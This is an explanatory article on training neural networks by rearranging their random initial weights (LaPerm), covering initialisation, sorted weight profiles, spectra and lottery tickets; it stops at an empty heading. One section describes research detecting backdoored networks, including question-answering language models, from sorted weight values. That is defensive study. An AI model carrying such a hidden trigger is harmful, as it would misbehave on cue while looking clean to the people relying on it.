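# Learning by Rearranging Random Weights: Permutation Training, Lottery Tickets and What Networks Learn

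## Weights, random starting values and what it means to rearrange them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as photographs with their correct labels. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) describes training a network as learning the values of its weights, but the paper's own experiments left the weights at their random starting values and only switched some of them off.

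Permutation training restricts the same process in a different way. It can rearrange the initial random weights among the connections but cannot change their values. Networks made in either way can classify images well. If putting arbitrary numbers in the right order can produce a good classifier, perhaps much of what ordinary training achieves also comes from the order of the weights, and finely adjusting each one matters less than the usual description suggests.

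### Neurons, layers and weight vectors

A neuron, in this setting, is a short calculation. It takes a list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation. The usual activation in the networks that matter here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one alone:

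output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. If a filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and the previous layer supplies 64 numbers per pixel, the filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

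The version of the order-versus-value question discussed here comes from Qiu and Suda's *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020). They treat all the incoming weights of one neuron as a single list, the weight vector, and flatten each convolutional filter into the same kind of list. This grouping matters because their version of permutation training rearranges weights only within a weight vector, never between neurons.

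### Where the weights start

Weights start at random values because neurons in a layer that began with the same incoming and outgoing weights would all compute the same output, receive the same corrections and stay identical throughout training. How large the random values should be depends on how many inputs each neuron has.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked this out for ReLU networks by tracking the variance of the neurons' totals from layer to layer. With n inputs per neuron and weights of mean zero, each layer multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var(w). The ½ appears because ReLU sets the negative half of the totals to zero. These factors multiply over many layers, so the signal fades towards zero if they are below 1 and explodes if they are above 1. Setting the factor to 1 gives a standard deviation of √(2/n) for the weights, the rule now known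 as He initialisation.

The older rule comes from Glorot and Bengio's *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). They assumed activations that behave almost linearly near zero, so the ½ does not appear. They considered both the signal moving forward through the network and the error signal that travels back from the output during training. The forward condition is n_in · Var(w) = 1, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer. The backward condition is n_out · Var(w) = 1, where n_out is the number of neurons in the layer. Both can hold only if n_in = n_out, so Glorot and Bengio compromised on Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

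Under the Glorot rule, the variance halves at every layer of a ReLU network with layers of equal width, so about a billionth of it remains after 30 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 30-layer network stalled completely with Glorot starting values but trained with their own. A 22-layer network trained with either, though its error began to fall sooner with theirs.

Each rule has a normal (bell-shaped) version and a uniform version with the same variance. The formulas below follow *torch.nn.init* (2019), the initialisation module of the widely used software library PyTorch. The last column gives their values for a layer of 100 ReLU neurons that each take in the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image.

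| Scheme | How each weight is distributed | With 784 inputs and 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| He normal | mean 0, standard deviation √(2/n_in) | standard deviation 0.051 |
| He uniform | evenly between ±√(6/n_in) | between ±0.087 |
| Glorot normal | mean 0, standard deviation √(2/(n_in + n_out)) | standard deviation 0.048 |
| Glorot uniform | evenly between ±√(6/(n_in + n_out)) | between ±0.082 |

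Qiu and Suda used all four as starting points. In ordinary training, the choice between normal and uniform matters little, because training can enlarge any weight that is too small. Permutation training can only rearrange the initial values, so the choice matters more. If a neuron has 784 weights drawn from the He normal scheme, about eight of them will on average lie beyond ±0.13. Under He uniform, none will lie beyond ±0.087, either before or after permutation training.

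The draws are also independent and come from the same distribution, so every order is equally probable. The starting order therefore holds no information about the task. Anything the order of the weights contributes to a trained network's accuracy comes from training or some other search.

### What SGD and Adam do to the weights

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss, and a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Glorot and Bengio, who used batches of ten, write this rule as θ ← θ − εg, where θ stands for all the weights, g for the average gradient over the batch and ε for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

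Under SGD, a weight with a gradient a thousand times larger moves a thousand times further. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced a method that evens this out. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). After correcting for the fact that both averages start at zero, it moves the weight by α · m/√v, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 5 and another a steady gradient of 0.005, m/√v is 1 for both, so both move by α, for which Kingma and Ba recommend a default of 0.001. When the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, so the steps become smaller. Adaptive optimisers like Adam are now standard in many applications, according to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026).

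### Location and value

Take a neuron with four inputs, no bias and the weight vector (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2), and give it the input (1, 3, 2, 0). The total is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = −0.4

and ReLU turns this into 0. Now exchange the first two weights, so that the vector reads (−0.4, 0.6, 0.1, −0.2). On the same input the total becomes

−0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

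and the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1.6, although it has exactly the four numbers it had before.

The four weights can be arranged in 24 orders, and on this input the totals range from −1.5 to 1.8. The highest total comes from pairing the largest weight with the largest input, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), all 24 orders give 0.1, because order matters only when the inputs differ. Differing inputs are the case of interest, since a neuron responds more to one pattern than another by weighting some inputs more heavily than others.

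The value of a weight is its number, and its location is the connection it sits on. The locations in a whole weight vector can be written as a ranking of its entries, counting from 0 for the smallest. The first vector above has the ranking (3, 0, 2, 1) and the second has (0, 3, 2, 1), but both have the same sorted values, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The sorted values and the ranking are together enough to rebuild the vector. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (Cai, Chen and Qiao, 2024) defines a permutation as a rearrangement of a vector's elements that leaves their values unchanged.

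Each SGD or Adam update changes the weights' values and, as a result, their ranking. In the He uniform example from the table, 784 weights share an interval about 0.175 wide, so neighbours in sorted order are roughly 0.0002 apart. A single Adam step of 0.001 can move a weight past four of its neighbours.

Ordinary training adds a long series of small changes to the initial weights. Each change depends on the ones before, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Qiu and Suda proposed replacing the addition at each step with a permutation, θₜ ← σₜ(θₜ₋₁). Since one permutation followed by another is again a permutation, the whole of training is then equivalent to a single reordering of the starting weights. In practice, their algorithm, LaPerm, still relies on an ordinary optimiser to choose the order. Cai and colleagues know of no method before LaPerm that trains by permuting weights.

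Even a single neuron's weights can be arranged in a very large number of orders. For 784 different weights, there are 784! orders (784 × 783 × … × 1), a number with more than 1,900 digits.

### Moving whole neurons, rescaling them and switching weights off

Researchers also use the word "permutation" for neuron relabelling, which has no effect on what a network computes. Suppose two neurons in a hidden layer output 1.6 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies these by 2 and −1. Its total is 3.2 − 0.5 = 2.7. If the two neurons swap places and keep their biases and all their weights, incoming and outgoing, the total becomes −0.5 + 3.2, which is still 2.7 because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The outgoing weights have to move too, because if they stayed in place, the total would be 0.5 × 2 − 1.6 × 1 = −0.6.

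If you reorder the rows of one layer's weight matrix and its biases by a permutation, and apply the inverse to the columns of the next layer's matrix, the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) state this rule in *Git Re-Basin* and credit Robert Hecht-Nielsen with noting it in 1990. A layer of d neurons has d! such relabellings, for any activation function (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image network, compared with perhaps 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

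These figures are large, but the weights inside weight vectors can be ordered in far more ways. A layer of 512 neurons with 512 inputs each allows (512!)⁵¹² orders, roughly 10 to the power 597,000, and nearly all of them change the function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that reordering the elements inside a convolutional filter likewise produces a different convolution rather than the same one under new labels. Relabelling neurons and reordering weights do overlap in one case. Relabelling the neurons of one layer reorders the entries of every weight vector in the next layer in the same way. Reordering the entries of weight vectors therefore leaves the function unchanged if the order changes in the same way for every neuron in the layer and the neurons of the previous layer are rearranged to match. Permutation training can reorder each neuron's weights differently.

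ReLU networks have a second operation that leaves their function unchanged, and this one does change the weights' values. It multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, as Zhao, Walters and Yu explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). Doubling the vector from the example gives (1.2, −0.8, 0.2, −0.4), which changes every value but keeps the ranking (3, 0, 2, 1). Two networks can thus compute the same function even if all their values differ. The rescaling does not work with the sigmoid or tanh activations of older networks, because doubling the input of those functions does not double the output.

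Masking sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged and in place. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, write it as m ∈ {0,1}^|θ|, where |θ| is the number of weights, and multiply it entry by entry with the weights. A zero switches a connection off, and the connections that remain form a subnetwork. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) turns the first vector of the example into (0.6, 0, 0.1, 0), so on the input (1, 3, 2, 0) the neuron outputs 0.8 instead of 0.

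A vector of N weights has 2ᴺ masks and, if its entries all differ, N! orders, so from four weights upwards there are more orders than masks. But a permutation can't discard unhelpful numbers as a mask can. It has to put them somewhere, and Cai and colleagues had to include a special construction in their proof to cancel them. The difference narrows when some of the starting weights are zero, because moving a zero from one connection to another switches the first on and the second off, so the permutation acts partly as a mask.

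### Three claims

Results about reordered and masked random networks tend to run together three statements of very different strength:

1. A good arrangement of the random weights exists.
2. A practical procedure can find it.
3. Ordinary training amounts to finding one.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows by proof, without any training, that a mask can select a subnetwork of a large enough random network that is about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. The proof gives no practical way to find that subnetwork among an astronomical number of candidates. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore treat the search as a separate problem. They first argue that good subnetworks should exist, then present an algorithm for finding them.

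The existence of an accurate arrangement does not establish the claim about ordinary training. SGD moves the weights through a continuous range of values, so it may settle on an accurate network that is not close to any arrangement of its starting weights. Finding an accurate arrangement by search does not establish the claim either, because that search is restricted to arrangements, and an unrestricted optimiser may reach the same accuracy in another way.

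The claim that ordinary training only rearranges the starting weights is literally false, since SGD and Adam change their values. A weaker version worth testing is that most of what training achieves comes from the reordering that happens along the way, and that the changes in value refine the result. Frankle and Carbin proposed a similar idea about masks in 2018, that training mostly picks out a favourable subset of the starting weights and develops it. They called this an "untested conjecture" and kept it separate from their main hypothesis, which is only that such subsets exist and train well on their own.

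## What sorted weights show about trained networks

Permutation training grew out of an observation about networks trained in the ordinary way. Qiu and Suda took VGG16, a standard image network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and examined the weights between its last convolutional layer and its first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons with 25,088 inputs each. For each neuron, they made a scatter plot of the weights' values against their positions in the weight vector. The plots were centred near zero and otherwise looked like noise. When they sorted each vector from smallest to largest and plotted it again, the 4,096 curves lay almost on top of one another.

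Qiu and Suda call a neuron's sorted weight vector a weight profile. It keeps the values of the weights but not their locations. In VGG16, the profiles differed in shape from layer to layer but were nearly identical within most layers. Qiu and Suda found the same pattern in every other pretrained image network they tried, including VGG19, MobileNet, Xception, four versions of ResNet, three of DenseNet and two of NASNet. It also appeared in GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers.

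Their inference was that sorting removes most of what distinguishes one neuron from another, so the distinguishing features must lie in the order of the weights. The location of the weights, they concluded, "holds most of the information encoded by the training". They later wrote each trained weight vector as

wⱼ = σⱼ(θ) + δⱼ

where θ is a list of values drawn from a distribution common to the layer, σⱼ puts them in neuron j's own order, and δⱼ is whatever remains. If the profiles nearly coincide, δⱼ can be small.

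### Random numbers also line up when sorted

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published Qiu and Suda's paper, but one of its reviewers doubted that the plots meant much. The reviewer pointed out that sorting 1,000 numbers from a Gaussian (normal) distribution gives a similar curve. VGG16's weights had probably started out Gaussian and might have stayed roughly Gaussian through training.

Probability theory supports the objection, and even gives a figure for how closely such curves should agree. Let F(x) be the probability that one draw is at most x, and let Fₙ(x) be the share of n independent draws that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the two:

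P(max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 25,088 this is about 0.009, so with 95% probability the share of a neuron's weights below any given value is within 0.9 percentage points of the true share. The bound has to widen only to about 0.015 to hold for all 4,096 neurons at once. Near the middle of a Gaussian, this gap moves the curve up or down by about 0.04 standard deviations, on a plot that spans about eight. The curves spread out visibly only at the ends. The largest of 25,088 Gaussian draws is typically about four standard deviations above the mean, and it varies by roughly 0.3 standard deviations from one list to the next.

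An untrained copy of the VGG16 layer would therefore also have 4,096 nearly identical weight profiles, so we cannot tell from the overlap alone where training stores information. The overlap also depends on the length of the vectors. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and the same 95% bound is 0.26, so profiles this short can look quite different by chance.

The formula with θ, σⱼ and δⱼ has the same weakness. If θ is the layer's average profile and σⱼ follows the ranking of neuron j's weights, δⱼ is small for both a trained layer and a table of random numbers. Qiu and Suda acknowledge that the decomposition is not unique unless one restricts θ and σⱼ.

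In most layers, the plots show no sign that training gave some neurons far larger weights than others, or gave some neurons a few huge weights and left their other weights near zero. The neurons in such a layer have nearly the same set of weight values, so most of the difference in what they respond to must come from the order of those values. But this is equally true before training, when the neurons respond to different random patterns.

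A ReLU network such as VGG16 also does not need similar profiles to work, because rescaling a neuron makes its profile steeper or flatter without changing the network's function. Similar starting values do seem to help permutation training, which cannot adjust them. In preliminary experiments, Qiu and Suda started it from dissimilar weight vectors, and the networks still learned but performed worse.

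### From uniform to roughly Gaussian

Qiu and Suda told the reviewer that they had also trained networks from other starting distributions, including uniform ones, at different scales. They said the trained weights were still roughly Gaussian, with similar profiles. If so, a Gaussian start does not fully explain the pattern. The reviewer was not fully convinced. All the weight profiles in the paper and its supplement came from pretrained ImageNet models, and Qiu and Suda did not explain in their reply how a uniform start would lead to roughly Gaussian weights.

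The paper's appendix offers a possible explanation, though Qiu and Suda use it to explain the spread of the weights, not the shape of their distribution. If training added many independent random amounts to each weight, the weights would follow the distribution of a sum of uniform numbers, which quickly comes to resemble a Gaussian as more numbers are added. Real updates are not independent, so this is only a rough model, but it would produce similar profiles in every neuron even if none of them had learned anything.

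The reply also counts against the idea that ordinary training mainly rearranges the initial weights, because reordering uniform values cannot make them Gaussian. A uniform distribution lies entirely within √3 ≈ 1.73 standard deviations of its mean. In a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, about one weight in twelve lies beyond that limit. Training must have given those weights values that none of the starting weights had.

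More recent measurements of language models also show that most trained weights are close to Gaussian. These models are usually transformers, which alternate between attention layers, where each word's representation takes in information from other words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) compared every weight matrix in the language model Llama-2-7B with its best-fitting Gaussian. For the feed-forward matrices and two of the four kinds of attention matrix (value and output), the largest gap between the cumulative distributions was under 0.01 in every layer. That is about the size of the bound for a single VGG16 neuron, but each of these matrices has more than ten million entries, and chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.0003, so the match is very close but not exact.

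The other two kinds of attention matrix, query and key, determine how strongly words draw on one another, and they deviated most from a Gaussian. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) reports the same division across 12 language models from seven families. Ding fitted a Weibull curve to the middle 80% of the weights' absolute values in each matrix. The curve's shape parameter, k, is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights, whatever their scale, and a lower k means that the values are more unevenly spread. The typical feed-forward matrix had a k between 1.186 and 1.204 in all 12 models. For the query and key matrices, k fell to between 0.76 and 0.99 in the two OLMo models and to between 1.10 and 1.16 in five others.

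*Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) uses the symmetry and tails of weight distributions to argue that the weights of large models in general are Gaussian. The query and key results suggest that this claim is too broad. All three studies pool the weights of a whole matrix, so they do not test whether its individual neurons have matching profiles.

### Comparing neurons, and comparing before with after

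The VGG16 plots compare the neurons of one trained layer with each other. Showing whether training rearranges the initial weights requires comparing their values before and after training. Another reviewer of Qiu and Suda's paper pointed out this difference, calling the first comparison spatial and the second temporal.

All the neurons in a layer can end up with a common profile of sorted weights that is quite different from the one they started with, so a common profile doesn't show that training only rearranged the initial weights. Similarly, two long English novels contain the letters of the alphabet in nearly the same proportions, so the difference between the stories must be in the order of the letters. But this doesn't mean that either novelist started with a fixed set of letters and rearranged it.

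Qiu and Suda trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tracked the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of each first-layer weight vector through 30 passes over the training data. With Adam, the distribution expanded, but adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made it collapse towards zero. With plain SGD, it expanded much less than with Adam alone. They concluded that the optimisers "not only permute the weights" but also frequently change their statistics, although the ranking of the weights still reflected much of the progress of learning.

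For larger models, the best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models whose published weights include those from before the first training step. Ding compared the initial and final weights in five sizes of Pythia. The feed-forward and attention-output matrices kept a k close to 1.20, but the scale of the attention-output matrices grew by 43% to 678%, depending on the model. In the middle of the distribution, the sorted values kept their shape and became steeper.

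These matrices might look as if training had reordered the initial values and then multiplied them all by a constant. Ding also measured the cosine similarity between initial and final weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Its median was between 0.03 and 0.47, depending on the model's size. A thorough reordering could produce such low figures, but so could changing every weight by a large amount. A stable shape and a low cosine therefore aren't enough to tell which happened.

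How far the weights moved does show that training did more than reorder them. Reordering a matrix's entries leaves its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) unchanged, so it cannot move the matrix by more than twice that norm. In Ding's comparison, the median movement ranged from 1.0 to 7.9 times the initial norm, depending on model size.

Some final weights also have no counterpart among the initial ones. In the smallest Pythia model, the largest weight outside the query, key and value matrices reached 1.2 by the end of training, more than 40 times the largest standard deviation among those matrices at the start. Ding found such isolated outliers in all eight models whose weights allowed the check. Permutation training learns without changing any values, so it could not produce these outliers.

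### What sorting removes

Two matrices with the same distribution of values can implement different functions, as Ding notes. Sorting each neuron's weights separately removes the information about how the neurons relate to each other. Suppose one neuron has the weights (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2). A second neuron could have the same vector, or the same values in the order (−0.2, 0.1, 0.6, −0.4). The two neurons' weight profiles are identical in both cases, but in the first the neurons are duplicates (if their biases match), and in the second they respond to different patterns.

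The difference is visible in the eigenvalues of the table of dot products of the weight vectors, which measure how the total squared weight is divided among independent directions. For the duplicates, the eigenvalues are 1.14 and 0, because both weight vectors lie along one direction. After the reordering, they are 0.59 and 0.55, an almost even split of the same total. The full set of eigenvalues for a weight matrix is called its spectrum.

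The spectrum of a large matrix of independent random entries with variance σ² follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the matrix has Q times as many rows as columns, with Q at least 1, dividing the products by the number of rows gives eigenvalues between σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and σ²(1 + 1/√Q)². The VGG16 layer has Q = 25,088/4,096 = 6.125, so its untrained spectrum would run from about 0.36σ² to 1.97σ² and stop sharply at both ends.

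The NeurIPS reviewer had recommended Martin and Mahoney's *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) as a source on the distribution of trained weights, but it mainly covers the spectrum, which can behave very differently. Their earlier paper, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), examines the corresponding layer in PyTorch's trained copy of VGG16. The layer's spectrum had no sharp upper edge. The density of large eigenvalues fell off as λ^(−2.3), where λ here is the eigenvalue, so eigenvalues twice as large were only about five times rarer. Most of the larger image and language networks they examined also had heavy-tailed spectra. In LeNet5, a small digit classifier, most of the spectrum still fitted the formula for random weights, with a few large eigenvalues outside it.

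A heavy-tailed spectrum can come from a few very large weights or from strong correlations among weights of ordinary size. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* states that the weights themselves need not be heavy-tailed. Shuffling the weights can distinguish between the two explanations. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) describes flattening the matrix into a list, randomly permuting all the entries and reshaping it into a matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement.

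*SETOL* (2025) reports that one trained matrix had a strongly heavy-tailed spectrum, but that the spectrum followed the Marchenko–Pastur law after the matrix's entries were randomly shuffled. An untrained matrix would have followed that law both before and after the shuffle, so the structure that training added to the spectrum depended on where the values sat. This makes the result better evidence for the importance of location than the overlapping profiles are. However, the shuffle moves weights between neurons as well as within them, so it reorders them more freely than permutation training does. The comparison also doesn't show whether training created the structure by moving the old values around or by making new ones.

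### Information in the sorted values

Some trained matrices keep unusual eigenvalues even after their entries are shuffled. A very large weight produces a large eigenvalue wherever it sits, so a few such weights can still push eigenvalues past the Marchenko–Pastur limit. *SETOL* calls these eigenvalues correlation traps. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses them to detect overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* also concludes that overfitting leaves a record in the spectrum. Shuffling preserves only the weights' values, so this record must be in those values.

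Research on backdoors provides a more direct test. A backdoor is a hidden modification that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a linear classifier to tell networks with backdoors from clean ones by their parameters alone. In one version, they flattened each of the network's parameter arrays, including each layer's weights, into a list and gave the classifier the sorted values. They also divided each array by its standard deviation, so the classifier could not rely on the overall size of the weights.

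They measured success by AUC, which is not the percentage of correct answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is the level of guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. For networks trained from random weights, taken from a 2022 detection competition, the results were:

| Network and task | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
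|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, 10 kinds of object | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| ResNet, 100 kinds of object | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Huster and colleagues repeated the test on 400 networks they had trained to classify pictures of clothing. The networks with backdoors were as accurate on ordinary pictures as the clean ones, at about 90% or 93% depending on the architecture. With sorted values, 20 example networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95. A classifier trained only on networks with one type of trigger also detected networks with another type, with AUCs between 0.83 and 1.0. Without sorting, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.63.

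The sorted values of a trained network thus contain information about what it learned, contrary to a strict reading of the location claim. The amount may be small, since the classifier answered only one yes-or-no question and had many labelled networks to learn from. Nothing in the result suggests that sorted values are enough to reconstruct what a network does. The sorting also covered whole arrays, including those of biases and normalisation layers, so the signal may not come from the weight profiles of individual neurons.

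Sorting can improve a classifier even when the order of the weights carries information. Two networks trained from different random weights can have equivalent neurons in different positions, so a classifier that compares them position by position is often comparing unrelated weights. Sorting removes this mismatch. Huster and colleagues also tested networks fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model, where the same position is likely to have a similar role in each network. Sorting usually did not improve the classifier on these networks and sometimes made it worse. For language models that answer questions, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

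## How a network is trained by permutation

A neuron with 784 inputs has too many possible orders to test one by one, so permutation training needs a rule for choosing among them. Qiu and Suda (2020) proposed two in *Permute to Train*. One works out swaps directly from the gradients. The other, lookahead permutation (LaPerm), lets an ordinary optimiser such as Adam change the weights freely for a while, then puts the original weights in the resulting order. *Train-by-Reconnect*, the version published at NeurIPS, includes only LaPerm, which Cai and colleagues also used in their experiments.

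### LaPerm step by step

Before training starts, LaPerm copies the initial weights and sorts each weight vector in the copy from smallest to largest. The values in this copy stay fixed throughout training. The optimiser trains the network as usual for k batches, where k, the sync period, is chosen in advance. LaPerm then ranks the entries of each weight vector and replaces the smallest entry with that vector's smallest initial value, the second smallest with the second smallest initial value, and so on. Qiu and Suda call this step synchronisation. The optimiser continues from the reordered weights for another k batches, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

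```
S ← initial weights, with each weight vector sorted
for t = 1, 2, 3, …
    take a random batch of training examples
    θ ← θ + update from the inner optimiser
    if t is a multiple of k:
        for each weight vector w in θ, with sorted copy s in S:
            R ← ranking of w (0 for the smallest entry)
            w[i] ← s[R[i]] for every position i
```

Suppose a neuron has the initial weights (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2), so its sorted copy is (−0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3). After k batches, the optimiser has moved the weights to (0.05, −0.6, 0.4, −0.1). Their ranks, counting from 0, are (2, 0, 3, 1), so the first position receives entry 2 of the sorted copy, which is 0.1, the second receives −0.5, the third 0.3 and the fourth −0.2. Synchronisation therefore returns (0.1, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2), which is the initial weights with 0.3 and 0.1 swapped.

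If training stops at a synchronisation, every weight vector holds exactly the numbers it started with. Many of the test networks also have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the signals between layers. The inner optimiser trains these layers' settings in the ordinary way and LaPerm does not rearrange them, so they can take new values.

LaPerm's name comes from the Lookahead optimiser of 2019, which also repeatedly runs another optimiser for k steps, but ends each round by moving the weights only part of the way towards the result.

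Ranking a vector of n weights means sorting it, which takes on the order of n log n operations. If one ordinary update costs T, the average cost of a LaPerm update is therefore

T + (1/k) · Σⱼ nⱼ log nⱼ

up to constant factors, where nⱼ is the length of weight vector j. The longest vectors in Conv13, a 14.9-million-weight image network from the experiments, have 4,608 entries. Sorting them takes roughly 12 comparisons per weight, which at k = 1,000 is about one comparison per weight every 80 batches. Qiu and Suda measured around 200 milliseconds per synchronisation for this network on a Google Colab GPU, or 25 seconds over a training run with 125 of them. The sorted copy also takes up as much memory as the weights themselves.

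### Synchronisation as a projection

Matching ranks may look like an arbitrary way to turn drifted weights back into initial values. In fact it gives the arrangement of the initial values that lies closest to the current weights. Write w for the current weight vector and u for any arrangement of its initial values. The squared distance between them is

‖w − u‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖u‖² − 2(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ)

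The first term does not depend on u, and the second is the same for every arrangement, because reordering numbers does not change the sum of their squares. The closest arrangement therefore has the largest sum of products. By the rearrangement inequality, this arrangement pairs the largest entry of w with the largest initial value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.

We can prove this by swapping two weights. Suppose that w_a is greater than w_b, but u_a is smaller than u_b. Exchanging u_a and u_b raises the sum of the products w_i u_i by (w_a − w_b)(u_b − u_a), which is positive. A swap can therefore bring any arrangement that disagrees with the order of w closer to w, so the rank-matched arrangement is the closest.

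In the example, the squared distance between the original order (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2) and the drifted weights is 0.1725. Exchanging the first and third values raises the sum of products by (0.4 − 0.05)(0.3 − 0.1) = 0.07, so the squared distance falls by twice that, 0.14, to 0.0325. None of the other 22 arrangements is closer.

Mathematicians call the step from a point to the nearest member of a set a projection. *Recent Results on Douglas-Rachford Methods for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2013) uses sorting in the same way to project onto the permutations of a list of numbers, and notes that the nearest permutation is not always unique. Two can be equally close if two of the current weights are equal. Cai and colleagues describe LaPerm as an "order-preserving projection" of freely trained weights onto the initial values, so LaPerm is gradient training with a projection every k batches.

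The arrangement nearest to a good set of weights may not be a good network, because squared distance counts every weight equally, while a network's output can depend heavily on some weights and hardly at all on others. A reviewer of Qiu and Suda's paper asked why LaPerm synchronises repeatedly instead of training normally and reordering the initial weights once at the end. Qiu and Suda tried this with a smaller network, Conv4, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. After 90 passes through the data and a single synchronisation at the end, the network was right 13.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the normalisation layers, which had adapted to the weights as they were before the reordering. With repeated synchronisation, the optimiser can repair the damage from each projection before the next one.

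### Snapping back to fixed values

Another reviewer described LaPerm as a regulariser, a restriction that discourages overfitting, because it "snaps back" the weights to their initial values. The reviewer also found it somewhat similar to quantisation, which restricts weights to a few values to save memory and computation.

LaPerm closely resembles a standard way of training quantised networks. *Economical Jet Taggers* (2025), a paper on compact networks for particle physics, describes this standard method as a gradient method combined with a step function. In its simplest form, the step function replaces every positive weight with q and every negative weight with −q, for some fixed number q. LaPerm also uses gradients to update the weights and then projects them onto allowed values.

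Quantisation, however, rounds each weight separately, so any number of weights can share a value, whereas LaPerm must use each initial value exactly once. If the first weight in the example had moved to 0.25 instead of 0.05, rounding to the nearest initial value would have put 0.3 in both the first and third positions. Synchronisation can use 0.3 only once, so it assigns 0.3 to the third position, where the weight is 0.4, and 0.1 to the first.

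The two methods also treat small changes differently. Training for quantisation usually keeps the unrounded weights, so small updates can accumulate until a weight rounds to a different value. LaPerm overwrites the weights, so a weight that has moved towards its neighbour in the ranking without passing it returns to its previous value. The change is lost, except for whatever remains in Adam's running averages, which the pseudocode never resets.

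Short weight vectors are especially prone to this. In a filter with 27 weights drawn from the He uniform scheme, the initial values are about 0.034 apart on average. If Adam moves a weight by 0.001 per batch, the weight needs about 34 batches in a constant direction to cover that gap. This may partly explain why Qiu and Suda got poor results when they synchronised after every batch.

At any value of k, synchronisation completely undoes changes that preserve the ranking of a neuron's weights, such as doubling them all or adding the same amount to each. Every synchronisation also restores the sum and the norm of each weight vector, so *Permute to Train* presents permutation as removing the need for a separate penalty on large weights. However, Qiu and Suda still applied an L2 penalty in their later CIFAR-10 experiments.

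Tightening the restriction gradually might work better. *PARQ* (2025) found that quantised training was more stable, and often reached better solutions, when the pull towards the allowed values grew stronger over time than when the weights had to take those values from the start. *PARQ* also proves that its algorithm converges, but the proof assumes a convex penalty. The arrangements of a weight vector do not form a convex set, since the point halfway between two arrangements is usually not an arrangement, so the proof does not directly apply to LaPerm.

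Qiu and Suda maintained that training by permutation is more than regularisation. The reviewer was not satisfied, but both descriptions can be true. Synchronisation does restrain the optimiser, as regularisation does. The final weights are also exactly the initial values, rearranged, so anything the network has learned in those weights must be in their order.

### Measuring changes of rank

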